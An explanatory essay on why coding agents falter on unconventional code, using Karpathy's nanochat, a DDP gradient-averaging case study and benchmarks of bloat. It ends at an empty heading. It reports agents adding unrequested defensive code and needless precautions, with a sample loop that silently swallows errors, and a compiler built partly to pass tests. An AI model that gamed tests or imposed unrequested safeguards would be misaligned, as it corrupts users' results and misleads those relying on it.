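# Why Coding Agents Struggle with Unusual and Original Code

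## What Karpathy reported about building nanochat

Coding agents are language models that write software with some independence. They work in a loop, reading a project's files, editing them, running the program and responding to the results. Two of the best known in 2025 were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In October of that year, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and Tesla's former director of AI, said that both had been "net unhelpful" to him in building nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot. *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he made nanochat for his education startup, EurekaAI. Karpathy suspected that his code was too unlike the code the models had learned from. If he was right, agents should do worse the further a program departs from common practice, and research code often departs a long way.

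### Models, agents and the data distribution

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, much of it from the internet and some of it code. They adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the network picks up knowledge during this process and also develops small internal circuits for more general skills, such as continuing a pattern that occurs only in its current input. The knowledge is blurry because trillions of tokens have to fit into a few billion weights, and Karpathy calls it a "hazy recollection" of the documents. The model has direct access, however, to everything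 in its context window, the text available to it while it works, which Karpathy compares to working memory.

An agent that edits an unusual program draws on both its weights, which encode the usual way to write such programs, and its context window, which contains the program itself. Much of Karpathy's complaint is that the weights kept overriding the context.

Companies that want a model to be good at code add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check such as a test suite passes or fails each attempt, and the training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely. Karpathy explained this to Patel with a math problem. If three out of a hundred attempts arrive at the right answer, the training reinforces everything in those three, including the wrong turns. He called it "sucking supervision through a straw" because a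 long piece of work yields a single number at the end. For code, a solution counts as good if the tests pass, so the training doesn't reward brevity or consistency with the surrounding project's conventions unless somebody builds that into the check.

The training distribution is the range of text and tasks a model was trained on, weighted by how often each kind occurred. Code is off the distribution to the extent that its structure, language or conventions were rare in training or absent from it. In later remarks quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that inside what the reinforcement learning covered "you fly", and outside the distribution "you're going to struggle". A program can be unusual because it uses something rare, such as an obscure programming language, or, as is mostly the case with nanochat, because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

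### The program

Karpathy described nanochat to Patel as an attempt at the simplest complete repository (a project's folder of code) for the whole process of building a ChatGPT clone. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described it in *nanochat* on the day of its release, 13 October 2025. It has around 8,000 lines, mostly Python with the PyTorch library for neural networks, plus a little Rust. The code first trains a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It then pretrains a network of about 561 million weights on some 24 gigabytes of web text, trains it further on 568,000 examples of conversations, exam questions and math problems, and runs a last supervised round on 21,400 examples. The repository also includes code for running the finished model and a web page for chatting with it. Renting a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors costs around $24 an hour, and four hours are enough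 to train a model that can hold a conversation.

An early README, which survives in a copy of the project on GitHub, gives the size as 8,304 lines in 44 files, or roughly 83,000 tokens. In its sample results, the chatbot's score on GSM8K, a set of school math exercises, rose from 4.55% to 7.58% after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

Few people would have a use for a chatbot as weak as nanochat's, but Karpathy wrote the code for people to learn from. It will be the final project of a course he is developing, and he advised Patel to study it by putting the code on one monitor and rebuilding it from scratch on the other, without copying and pasting. Every unnecessary line would give each student more to work through. Nanochat therefore deliberately leaves out the kind of complexity found in more widely used software, which has developed under other pressures. In the notes to *rustbpe*,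 a later standalone version of the tokenizer on PyPI, Karpathy says that the existing HuggingFace library carries "significant complexity from years of accumulated tokenizer variants".

### The complaint

Somebody asked Karpathy on X how much of the code he had written by hand. He replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)", according to a Hacker News thread that reproduces his answer. He had tried Claude and Codex agents "a few times" but found they did not work well enough and were "net unhelpful", and he suggested a reason: "possibly the repo is too far off the data distribution".

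An agent can produce working code and still be no net help if requesting, reading and repairing the code takes longer than writing it by hand.

Patel asked for the reasons a day or two after the release. Karpathy had spent a bit more than a month on the project, and he began by sorting programmers into three groups. Some refuse language models altogether, which he thought was probably no longer right. Others, himself included, write much of the code from scratch with autocomplete: a model proposes the next stretch of code at the cursor, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke, edits it or types on. The last group describes the wanted result in English and lets an agent write it. Karpathy had himself coined the name for this, "vibe coding". Agents do well, he said, on boilerplate, the routine code that appears in nearly the same form in many projects, because the training data hold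 so many examples of it. Nanochat was "intellectually intense code" in which everything had to be precisely arranged. There, as he told Patel, several things went wrong:

- The models kept misunderstanding the program. They had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things" and took his code for normal code, for instance by pressing on him a standard PyTorch component for synchronizing gradients that he had deliberately replaced.
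- They kept spoiling the style.
- They were over-defensive. They added try-catch statements, which intercept errors while a program runs, as if for a commercial product. Karpathy's code rests on a number of assumptions, and he was content to let it.
- They made the code base longer and more complicated.
- They repeatedly used deprecated APIs, meaning library functions that the library's maintainers advise against and may remove.
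- Telling them what he wanted took too much typing.

Patel asked why a model could not add RoPE embeddings (a common way of encoding the order of tokens) when told to, since the techniques in nanochat mostly come from published papers. "They know, but they don't fully know," Karpathy replied. The models had some knowledge of the technique but could not fit it into his repository, which had its own style and custom parts built on assumptions about one another. He said the models were weak at "code that has never been written before", and gave this as a reason for expecting AI to take longer to automate AI research.

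Autocomplete suited Karpathy better because he could specify code without describing it in English, as he had to with an agent. He went to the place where the code belonged and typed its first few letters, and the position and the letters gave the model most of the information it needed. He called this a very high-bandwidth way to specify what you want. *How Andrej Karpathy's LLM Workflow is Redefining Developer Productivity* (Madan, 2025) summarizes a post from that summer in which he estimated that such completions made up about 75% of the help he got from models. Working this way also makes it easier to catch a model drifting toward the usual way of doing things, because the programmer sees autocomplete's drift within a line or two, whereas an agent can carry the same tendency through several files.

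### What did work

Karpathy also described cases where coding agents worked. He partly vibe-coded the component of nanochat that generates a report at the end of a run, with the size of the code base, the scores after each stage of training and the total time. He told Patel that this component was closer to boilerplate, that nothing critical depended on it, and that it works fine.

Karpathy let models write some of the tokenizer in Rust, a language fairly new to him. He already had a Python version that he understood completely, and he wanted a faster one. The tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible values of a byte as its tokens, merges the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. He said that there is a great deal of Rust in the training data and that he had tests. The test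 file in Docs.rs' *rustbpe 0.1.0*, from the later standalone release, shows how strict such tests can be. It compares a slow Python version, an optimized Python version, the HuggingFace library and the new Rust code, which should all produce the same merges, vocabulary and tokens. An agent with that test file has an exact description of the right answer and can check its work automatically, which is close to the conditions under which reinforcement learning trains these models.

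In the notes to that release on PyPI, Karpathy credits "significant help" from ChatGPT and Claude Code, reports that the equality tests pass as far as he is aware, and apologizes in case some of the Rust is not "properly arranged". He had refused to compromise on arrangement in the Python code, but he was in no position to insist on it in Rust. The tests showed that the code gave the right output, but nobody who knew Rust as well as Karpathy knows Python had checked whether it was bloated or unidiomatic.

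His third use involved no agent. When he had twenty minutes to spare, he pasted the entire repository into GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and asked it questions. He told Patel that the answers were often "not too bad", and surprisingly good compared with what existed a year earlier. According to Madan, Karpathy already saved that model for the hardest bugs, and it had found at least one after he, his autocomplete and his agent had all been stuck for ten minutes. With all of nanochat in its context window, the model does not have to rely on hazy recollection of the code, and because it only answers questions, it cannot clutter the files.

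Other people found some use for agents with nanochat from the first day. The released model was designed for Nvidia hardware, but Willison had Claude Code work on a copy of the repository until the model ran on a Mac's CPU. The result was a separate throwaway script that only had to run.

### How far to trust the account

Karpathy's account is limited evidence because it comes from one expert who tried agents a few times on one project. He published no session logs or prompts, and he did not count how often the agents went wrong or measure how long the repairs took. The agents ran on models from autumn 2025, and his view of agents changed from that December on. His complaints are still credible as a description, because he had built every stage of such a system before, knew exactly what he wanted, and spoke while the work was fresh.

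In the post, Karpathy only guessed at why the models struggled with his code, qualifying his explanation with "possibly." In the interview, he said without that hedge that they misunderstood the code because they remembered the typical ways of doing things too well. The only new evidence he offered was the examples themselves.

One cause also can't easily explain the whole list, because Karpathy had made some of the same complaints about other code. Madan's article, published on 30 August, six weeks before the release, already includes his complaints about excessive try-catch statements, overcomplicated abstractions and bloat. Four days before the release, Karpathy (2025) posted that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and wondered what the labs were doing to them during reinforcement learning. That is another explanation, and it would apply to ordinary programs too. The misreadings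 of nanochat's structure fit "off the distribution" best. I think the failure to fit known techniques into the repository also belongs there, but I am less confident about that.

Karpathy's expertise might also explain the contrast between the Python and the Rust. One Hacker News commenter argued that language models are mediocre at almost everything, so they will always look worse than the user at whatever the user is expert in. Another had noticed that interface specialists would not let Claude Code work on the interface but trusted it with algorithms, while algorithm specialists said the reverse. Karpathy is an expert in PyTorch training code and a newcomer to Rust, so his experience fits this explanation about as well as it fits his own. A single project cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A test would have to vary how unusual the code is while keeping the same judge.

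Many early readers found the complaint unsurprising. On Hacker News, Willison wrote that agents were never likely to help much if the goal was the tightest possible 8,000 lines, with an emphasis on concision and teaching. Another commenter said that Karpathy's decision to try agents at all suggested they had helped him before. Karpathy did tell Patel that he used Claude and Codex daily and found them extremely impressive. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that when Karpathy said in the same interview that agents would take a decade, he meant a system one could hire like an employee or an intern, rather than current coding tools.

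Not everyone agreed that nanochat was so unusual. One commenter in the Hacker News thread denied that it was novel and was surprised that agents had failed at it. Another thought it was not very far out of distribution, because the mathematics and concepts are well understood. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Karpathy's standards were very high and his problems unusually hard for models, but he had also seen models repeatedly make the same mistake or attempt the same change. Mowshowitz thought it was reasonable for a model to assume at first that Karpathy had not written his own version of a standard PyTorch component, since almost nobody does. The problem, in his view, is that the assumption persists after the model is told otherwise.

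## Why agents return to the common way of doing things

Karpathy told Patel that the models kept recommending PyTorch's Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), which synchronizes gradients, and were "very concerned" that he wasn't using it. Unlike most of his complaints, this one is specific enough to check against the code.

### Training on eight GPUs

Nanochat trains on eight GPUs. Each holds a complete copy of the network and reads different text. In drixo's *nanochatt / scripts /base_train.py*, a copy of the training script from December 2025, each GPU reads 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 65,536 tokens, for a total of 524,288 across all eight. Each GPU then runs a backward pass, which works back through the network from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient. The gradient contains one number for each weight, which measures how fast the prediction error would change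 if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

Because the eight copies read different text, they get eight different gradients. If each copy applied its own, the copies would drift apart from the first step, and the machine would end up training eight separate models on an eighth of the data each. Training needs the gradient of the average error over all 524,288 tokens, which is the average of the eight gradients:

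g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

With DDP, a programmer gets this average by wrapping the model in one line of code, without changing the training loop. According to PyTorch's documentation, DDP first copies the weights from one process to all the others, so every copy starts out identical, and sorts the gradients into groups called buckets. During the backward pass, once all the gradients in a bucket are ready, DDP starts an all-reduce, an operation that combines numbers from all the GPUs and gives every GPU the full result. The GPUs can exchange one bucket while they are still computing the next. DDP then writes the averages where the optimizer reads its gradients, so the optimizer can run as it would on a single GPU.

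### Averaging inside the optimizer

Nanochat's October 2025 code has no DDP wrapper. After the backward pass, each GPU has only its own gradient, and the gradients aren't averaged until the training loop steps the optimizers.

Karpathy used AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, for the token embeddings and the output layer, and Muon, a newer optimizer, for the large matrices inside the network. For AdamW, a reduce-scatter averages the gradients from the eight GPUs and gives each GPU one eighth of the result. Each GPU updates the corresponding eighth of the weights, and an all-gather then copies the updated pieces to every GPU. Muon has to process each matrix as a whole, so the code assigns the matrices eight at a time, one to each GPU. Each GPU gets the averaged gradient for its matrix, updates the matrix and shares it with the others.

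This arrangement adds little communication because an efficient all-reduce is itself a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. ngc92 (2024) explained in *Zero update*, a correction to Karpathy's earlier training program llm.c, that the optimizer's update can go between these two steps. The GPUs exchange about as much data as they would with DDP, but they divide up the optimizer's work and the memory for its running averages, which DDP would duplicate on every GPU. The idea comes from a published method called ZeRO, which a comment in nanochat's AdamW file mentions by name.

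Karpathy's routine also draws on earlier code. The same file credits modded-nanogpt, a project in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, and the Muon file has a similar credit. KellerJordan's README for *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) traces that project's code back through llm.c to NanoGPT, also by Karpathy. The project had been public since June 2024 and had 2,272 stars on GitHub by February 2025, so the training data for models trained in 2025 may well have included some version of it.

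The models had probably seen much less of the exact pattern. *Modded-NanoGPT Walkthrough II* (2025), written around June of that year, describes a version of Muon in which the GPUs average their gradients before the optimizer's step begins. Averaging inside the step therefore seems to have been fairly new when Karpathy adopted it. It was rare, especially in programs meant for teaching, but it had been done before. This example supports the claim that the models were weak at an uncommon arrangement of published parts, which is narrower than Karpathy's claim that they are weak at code that "has never been written before".

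### What adding DDP would do

Suppose an agent wraps the model in DDP and leaves the optimizers as they are. DDP gives all eight GPUs the same averaged gradient. The optimizers then average these eight identical copies, which changes nothing apart from rounding but makes the GPUs exchange gradients a second time.

The traffic is easy to estimate. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU cuts its gradient into eight pieces and passes pieces to its neighbor, seven times while the GPUs add up the pieces and seven more while they share the totals. AWS gives the general factor as 2(r − 1)/r for r GPUs, and (r − 1)/r for a reduce-scatter or an all-gather alone. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* has the same cost for a reduce-scatter on a ring. With 561 million weights at 2 bytes each, the gradient takes up 1.12 GB, and each GPU sends

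2 × 7/8 × 1.12 GB ≈ 1.96 GB

per step. Nanochat's reduce-scatter and all-gather add up to the same 1.96 GB, so putting DDP on top brings the total to about 3.9 GB. The real amounts are larger. The October code stores only the token embeddings, some 84 million weights, in 2 bytes and all the others in 4, which makes about 3.6 GB per exchange and over 7 GB for two. The ratio hardly changes.

Doubling the traffic would make the run only somewhat slower, since computation takes up most of each step, and the model would be just as good. A test that compares weights or scores would pass, so somebody would have to time the steps or look at a profile to notice the mistake. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests would not discourage it either.

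People make this kind of mistake too. llm.c, written well before the agents of 2025, ran a full all-reduce on gradients when each GPU needed only one piece of them. Someone in the thread replied "good catch" and admitted that the program had been communicating far more than it had to. Karpathy merged ngc92's correction.

The December copy of the training script is an exception to the rule that the result stays the same. It clips gradients, scaling down any gradient longer than a set limit, here 1.0, so that a single odd batch can't throw the weights off. It does this on each GPU before the optimizers average. If two GPUs have gradients of 3 and −1 for a single weight, clipping first gives 1 and −1, which average to 0, so the weight doesn't move. DDP would average first and get 1, which is within the limit, so the weight would move. DDP would therefore alter the training at some steps in that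 version of the program. An exact comparison of the weights could reveal the change, but a test that only checked whether the error was falling would still pass.

### Habit against evidence

Karpathy's explanation implies that an agent will return to the common way of doing things unless the evidence in its context window is stronger than the expectation stored in its weights.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much evidence that would take. In its odds form it reads:

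odds of the rare convention after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the convention is rare / probability of the evidence if it is common)

In an example with invented numbers, one convention is 1,000 times more common than another. The odds on the rare one start at 1 to 1,000, so a reader should bet on it only if the evidence is more than 1,000 times more likely under the rare convention. An optimizer with an unusual name might be 50 times more likely in a program that does its own averaging than in one that uses DDP. That moves the odds to 1 to 20, and a sensible reader still bets on DDP. A second, independent clue of the same strength makes the odds 2.5 to 1 in favor of the rare convention. Nobody has shown that language models carry out this calculation, but it does show that guessing the common convention from thin evidence is reasonable.

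Nanochat, however, contained strong evidence that it doesn't use DDP. Its optimizer files explicitly average gradients across GPUs, which programs that use DDP hardly ever do. The agents may never have opened those files. In that case, they saw a training loop that runs on eight GPUs, computes gradients and steps the optimizers without any visible exchange between GPUs, which would be a serious bug in most programs. The October code also uses a variable called `ddp` to record whether several GPUs are in use, so a search for that name would seem to confirm that the program uses DDP. Alternatively, the agents may have read the right lines but given them too little weight, or understood them and still preferred the standard component. We can't tell which happened without session logs. Karpathy's account of memory overriding context fits only the case where the agents read the lines and still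 misunderstood them.

The same misreading appears in documentation for nanochat's later code. Mintlify's *distributed training* page states that PyTorch DDP averages the gradients automatically and that the program needs no explicit communication code. That account follows the common convention, even though another page on the same site correctly describes how the optimizers scatter and gather the gradients. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the pages.

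A model retains far more about each token in its context than about each token in its training data, so it is a little surprising that trained habits can override the context. By Patel's comparison, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each token it reads in training. While it works, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. But to use that information, the model has to identify which of thousands of lines settles the matter, and its habits may determine what it looks for. Karpathy proposes removing some of the model's knowledge. He thinks that agents rely on it too much and might be better at departing from familiar approaches if they had memorized less, and he wants researchers to find a way of keeping only a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability. This is a research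 idea that the DDP episode doesn't test.

### Experiments on defaults and altered rules

A single anecdote can't show whether an agent followed habit or just hadn't opened the relevant file, so experiments matter. The simplest ones let a model choose freely and record what it picks. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) did this with eight models. They consistently chose well-established libraries over newer ones that were gaining users quickly, and they strongly preferred Python even where it was a poor fit. For high-performance projects, Python was still the most used language in 58% of cases. After recommending a language for a new project, the models wrote the code in a different one 83% of the time. So they could often identify a more suitable language but fell back on habit when writing the code.

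All the models in the study had similar preferences. The study says the likely cause is training on large collections of GitHub code and on tests centered on Python, which partly fits Karpathy's explanation. The study shows that the expectation is strong, but its tasks left the language open, whereas nanochat's code had already settled how to average gradients. It therefore can't show that the expectation overrides contrary evidence.

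Research on deprecated functions, another item on Karpathy's list, comes closer because the surrounding code varies. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 145 pairs of an outdated function and its replacement from eight popular Python libraries, and gave seven models 28,125 pieces of code to complete. All the models sometimes chose the outdated function, and they did so much more often when the code came from a program that had used it. Context therefore had a large effect, and it could lead the model toward old practice as well as away from it. Old functions also have advantages unrelated to judgment. They had years to accumulate examples, and a model can't know of a deprecation announced after its training data ends unless someone mentions it in the context window.

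The most direct test states an unusual rule outright and checks whether the model follows it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu, Ross and colleagues, 2023), the classic example, took eleven tasks that models did well on and changed one assumption in each. One task had models add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, and another used an invented programming language identical to Python except that it counted list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4, then the strongest model, was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and far worse in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Arithmetic is no harder in base 9, which suggests that the difference comes from practice. The paper also checked separately that the models had understood the altered rule, so simple misreading is a less likely explanation. Still,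 the models usually scored well above chance, so they had a general skill that was weaker where they had had less practice.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but the effect persisted in the first models that reason at length before they answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 hard competition problems slightly, so that they looked much the same but the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 percentage points lower than on the original problems, and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12.9 points lower. In some of the errors, the model applied a familiar technique without checking whether it still suited the problem. The altered problems were also harder, which would lower anyone's score, so habit does not explain all of the loss.

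*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), by Jang, Kim, Park and colleagues, provides the closest parallel to nanochat. They rewrote well-known puzzles and math problems so that the familiar solution was wrong, and reasoning models often went back to it anyway. In some cases the model identified the changed condition in its reasoning, concluded that the question must contain a mistake, and solved the original version. An agent does something very similar when it finds no DDP in a training program and assumes the omission is an oversight.

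These experiments show that models can follow habit instead of an explicit instruction. They are weak evidence of how often today's agents do this, because the models are from 2025 or earlier and most of the tasks are short puzzles. An agent working in a repository can also run the program, which the tested models could not do. The tendency to add unnecessary error handling may come partly from the same habit, but it has other possible causes. Tests in esoteric programming languages go further by making nearly everything unfamiliar.

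### A compiler assembled from known designs

Agents that rely on common designs can still build large and difficult things. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no internet access. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, and it passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

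A C compiler is hard to write, but it has many precedents. The language has a written standard, textbooks explain how to divide up the work, and several complete compilers are public. Carlini could also check the agents' compiler against one of them, GCC. When the agents got stuck on the kernel, he had GCC compile most of its files and their own compiler the rest, so that a failure pointed to a small group of files. Nanochat's Rust tokenizer had the same advantage on a much smaller scale. The agents did worse on speed, which the tests did not measure. The code their compiler produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

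Chris Lattner created LLVM, the framework behind many modern compilers, and Clang, its C compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called the agents' compiler a real milestone and compared it to a competent textbook implementation. He found nothing new in its structure, which resembled that of established compilers, including LLVM. In some of their choices, the agents seemed to him to have aimed at passing the tests, where an experienced engineer would have built something more general. He concluded that agents can now carry out known designs at scale, but that inventing new ones is a different ability.

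That fits the DDP example. Each part of nanochat's gradient routine existed somewhere, as each part of a compiler does, but the parts had appeared together in that form less often. Carlini wanted the usual arrangement for his compiler, so the agents' habits helped him through 100,000 lines, whereas nanochat's arrangement was unusual enough that habit led agents wrong on a few dozen lines.

But one project can't prove that agents are unable to invent a design. Carlini asked for a working C compiler, and a sensible engineer would also have used a conventional structure, because a novel one would have added needless risk.

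### When the common way is right

Most people who ask for code want it written the common way. An established library has documentation, maintainers who fix its bugs, and users who have already run into the problems. The next programmer will probably know it. Someone who doesn't name a library rarely wants an unusual one, so part of what the preference study measured as bias helps users. Choosing Python for a project that needs speed is harder to defend, particularly when the model has just recommended another language.

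DDP has a practical advantage over the routine in nanochat because it exchanges gradients while the backward pass is still running, whereas nanochat waits until the pass is over. In modded-nanogpt, *Adam Gradient Sync in Backward Hooks* (akash5474, 2025) moved part of the exchange out of the optimizer's step and into the backward pass, much as DDP does, and cut a run from about 141.5 seconds to 140.8. That half a percent matters in modded-nanogpt because the project is a race. Karpathy wanted code that students could follow, and he accepted the slowdown in order to drop a component.

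The agents' concern was also reasonable, at least the first time they raised it. If a program omits gradient averaging by mistake, no error message appears. The eight copies of the model drift apart, the training loss still falls, and the owner pays for eight GPUs to get a model trained on one GPU's share of the data. Far more people probably forget DDP than leave it out on purpose, and a question about it takes seconds to answer. A model trained to assume that every omission is deliberate would help Karpathy but be less useful to most other people.

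As Mowshowitz argued, that defense no longer holds once the author has explained the choice. The explanation completely changes the odds, so it no longer matters how common DDP is elsewhere.

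## Why agents write more code than the task needs

Habit can explain why an agent recommends DDP for a program that doesn't use it, but it explains less well why agents write so much code. Karpathy complained about bloat before he released nanochat, and researchers have since measured it in ordinary programs.

### Kinds of excess

Defensive error handling is code that deals with failures, such as the try-catch statements Karpathy objected to. It is unnecessary when the failure can't happen or when the program should stop instead.

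Agents also add options and abstractions that nobody requested. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) calls a change "overengineered" if it contains classes or settings the reference solution doesn't need, wraps functions in extra layers, or prepares for future extensions nobody mentioned. An agent's change would fit this definition if the task was to read one file format and the agent wrote a general system for file formats that supported only that one.

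Some of the extra code is duplicated, meaning that it does the same job in several places. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) describes a program whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 as Claude Opus 4.7 added features. The agent wrote a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options, where one short helper function would have been enough. Agents can also duplicate whole features. In *sudo L7* (2026), a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations among several organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed, but the app ended up with two code paths for one feature.

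Dead code is code that a program no longer uses, often because an agent wrote a replacement and left the original in place. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that Karpathy complained about this in January 2026. Dead code does no harm when the program runs, but a student of nanochat could spend ten minutes on a function before finding that nothing calls it.

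### A training script that never stops

Suppose a researcher trains a chatbot on conversations, eight at a time, and the model's code raises an error if a conversation is longer than 2,048 tokens. The training loop is five lines of Python:

```python
for inputs, targets in loader:
    loss = model(inputs, targets)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

At the first conversation that is too long, the program stops and prints the line where the error occurred. The researcher can then shorten the long conversations, remove them or raise the limit. An agent might write this "safer" version instead:

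```python
for inputs, targets in loader:
    try:
        loss = model(inputs, targets)
        loss.backward()
        optimizer.step()
        optimizer.zero_grad()
    except Exception:
        continue
```

Here `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error, and `continue` moves on to the next batch without printing anything. If 3% of the conversations are too long and they come in random order, the chance that a batch of eight contains at least one is

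1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22

So the script throws away 22% of the batches. It loses every long conversation, and for each of those it also loses about six that were fine. The training loss still falls, and the finished model seems normal until somebody has a long conversation with it.

The damage is greater if the researcher is comparing two methods. Suppose a new tokenizer cuts the same text into more tokens, so that 6% of the conversations are too long. The script then discards 1 − 0.94⁸ ≈ 39% of the batches. If it crashed instead, the researcher would lose a few minutes. But because it keeps running, the model with the old tokenizer trains on 78% of the data and the model with the new one on 61%, and the researcher will probably attribute the difference in their scores to the tokenizer itself.

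The longer script also hides other errors. If the GPU runs out of memory halfway through the backward pass, the script skips the line that clears the gradients, so the ones already stored get added to the next batch's gradients. If a typo breaks every batch, the loop finishes almost at once without training the model.

Similar code would make sense in a web server, because one malformed request shouldn't interrupt the others. Even a training run can skip a damaged batch, if the code catches one specific error, counts the skips and stops the run after a few.

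*Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has an example of the same fault from business software. A function looks up a number in a database and returns 0 if the lookup fails, so the rest of the program can't distinguish a failed lookup from a real zero.

### Measuring the excess

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take precautions they don't need, using 200 pairs of tasks written for 50 real repositories. The two tasks in a pair differ only in one fact that determines whether a precaution is necessary, such as whether the program can regenerate a lost file. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted every task three times. Another agent judged whether each run contained the precaution, and its verdicts agreed with human labels 96.5% of the time.

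Agents took the precaution in 24.2% of runs even when the fact made it pointless, compared with 48.4% when the fact was missing, so they used the evidence, but unreliably. The rate of needless precautions ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Agents still completed the task correctly in 92.7% of the runs with needless precautions, so a benchmark that only checks whether the code works would miss nearly all of them. The figures cover extra testing and backups as well as extra code. They are probably higher than in everyday use, because Luo and colleagues modeled the tasks on situations in real sessions where agents had taken excessive precautions.

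The effect depended heavily on the kind of evidence. When the user's instruction set a limit, for example on the number of repetitions, the rate of excess fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. When the evidence showed that the failure couldn't occur, for instance because the program never makes two calls at once, the rate fell only from 39.2% to 30.2%. The smaller drop matters for nanochat because its code relies on assumptions of this second kind.

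Orlanski and colleagues measured duplication and structural decay. They had 15 models build 36 programs from scratch and extend them in stages, 196 in all. Their verbosity score is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Their erosion score is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

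weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the combined weight of all functions with more than 10 paths, divided by the combined weight of all functions. A program might have one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 20 × √100 = 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, which weigh 4 × √25 = 20 each. Its erosion is 200 / (200 + 10 × 20) = 0.5.

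| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, average over all stages | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 473 open-source Python repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told which wasteful patterns to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Hobby projects scored about as well as famous ones, so professional polish alone doesn't explain the gap. As the agents' programs grew, structural duplication rose by 96%, while the density of the other wasteful patterns hardly changed. The comparison somewhat favors the human code, because some of the 137 patterns come from habits people had noticed in agents, and the agents had no reviewer and no instructions about quality.

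Differences between agent and human code look much smaller in changes that people submit to projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes by five agents with changes by human programmers. Authorship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how deeply the code was nested and how often it branched, and about 5% of the variation in the density of maintainability problems. Claude Code's typical change was nested four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and the humans. The agents worked in repositories that already had a structure, often with a person deciding what to submit, which may be why they did better than agents starting from an empty folder. The agents and humans also did different tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled.

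*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes an analysis of GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic checkers rose and stayed higher. An earlier comparison cited in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found 63% more "code smells", or signs of poor structure, in AI-generated code than in human code.

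### Does the excess do harm?

A long program can still be easy to work with. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Shaswat Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how easy agent code is to build on by removing functions from real repositories and having an agent rewrite them. An agent then attempted a further task twice, once on top of the rewritten code and once on top of the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it solved fewer tasks when it built on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the other four it solved as many or more, though the clearest of those results came from only 16 tasks.

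Changes in error handling predicted which tasks would fail, but the size and complexity of the rewritten code didn't. In some cases the agent's code quietly supplied an empty value where the human code would have raised an error, much as the training script skipped a batch. Among the tasks where the two versions led to different outcomes, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high when the error handling had changed. However, a model that examined the failures on agent code traced only about a fifth of them to the altered behavior.

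*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also found that tidiness had little effect on success. Across 33 tasks and six pairs of clean and messy code, agents finished as many tasks in the messy versions as in the clean ones, though they left a smaller footprint in the clean ones.

People who have to accept the code react more strongly. Luo and colleagues had twenty experienced developers rate 800 successful runs without knowing which ones contained needless precautions. Runs with needless precautions averaged 2.58 out of 5, while the others averaged 3.85. The developers would have accepted 38% of the runs with needless precautions as they were, compared with 78% of the others.

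### Possible causes

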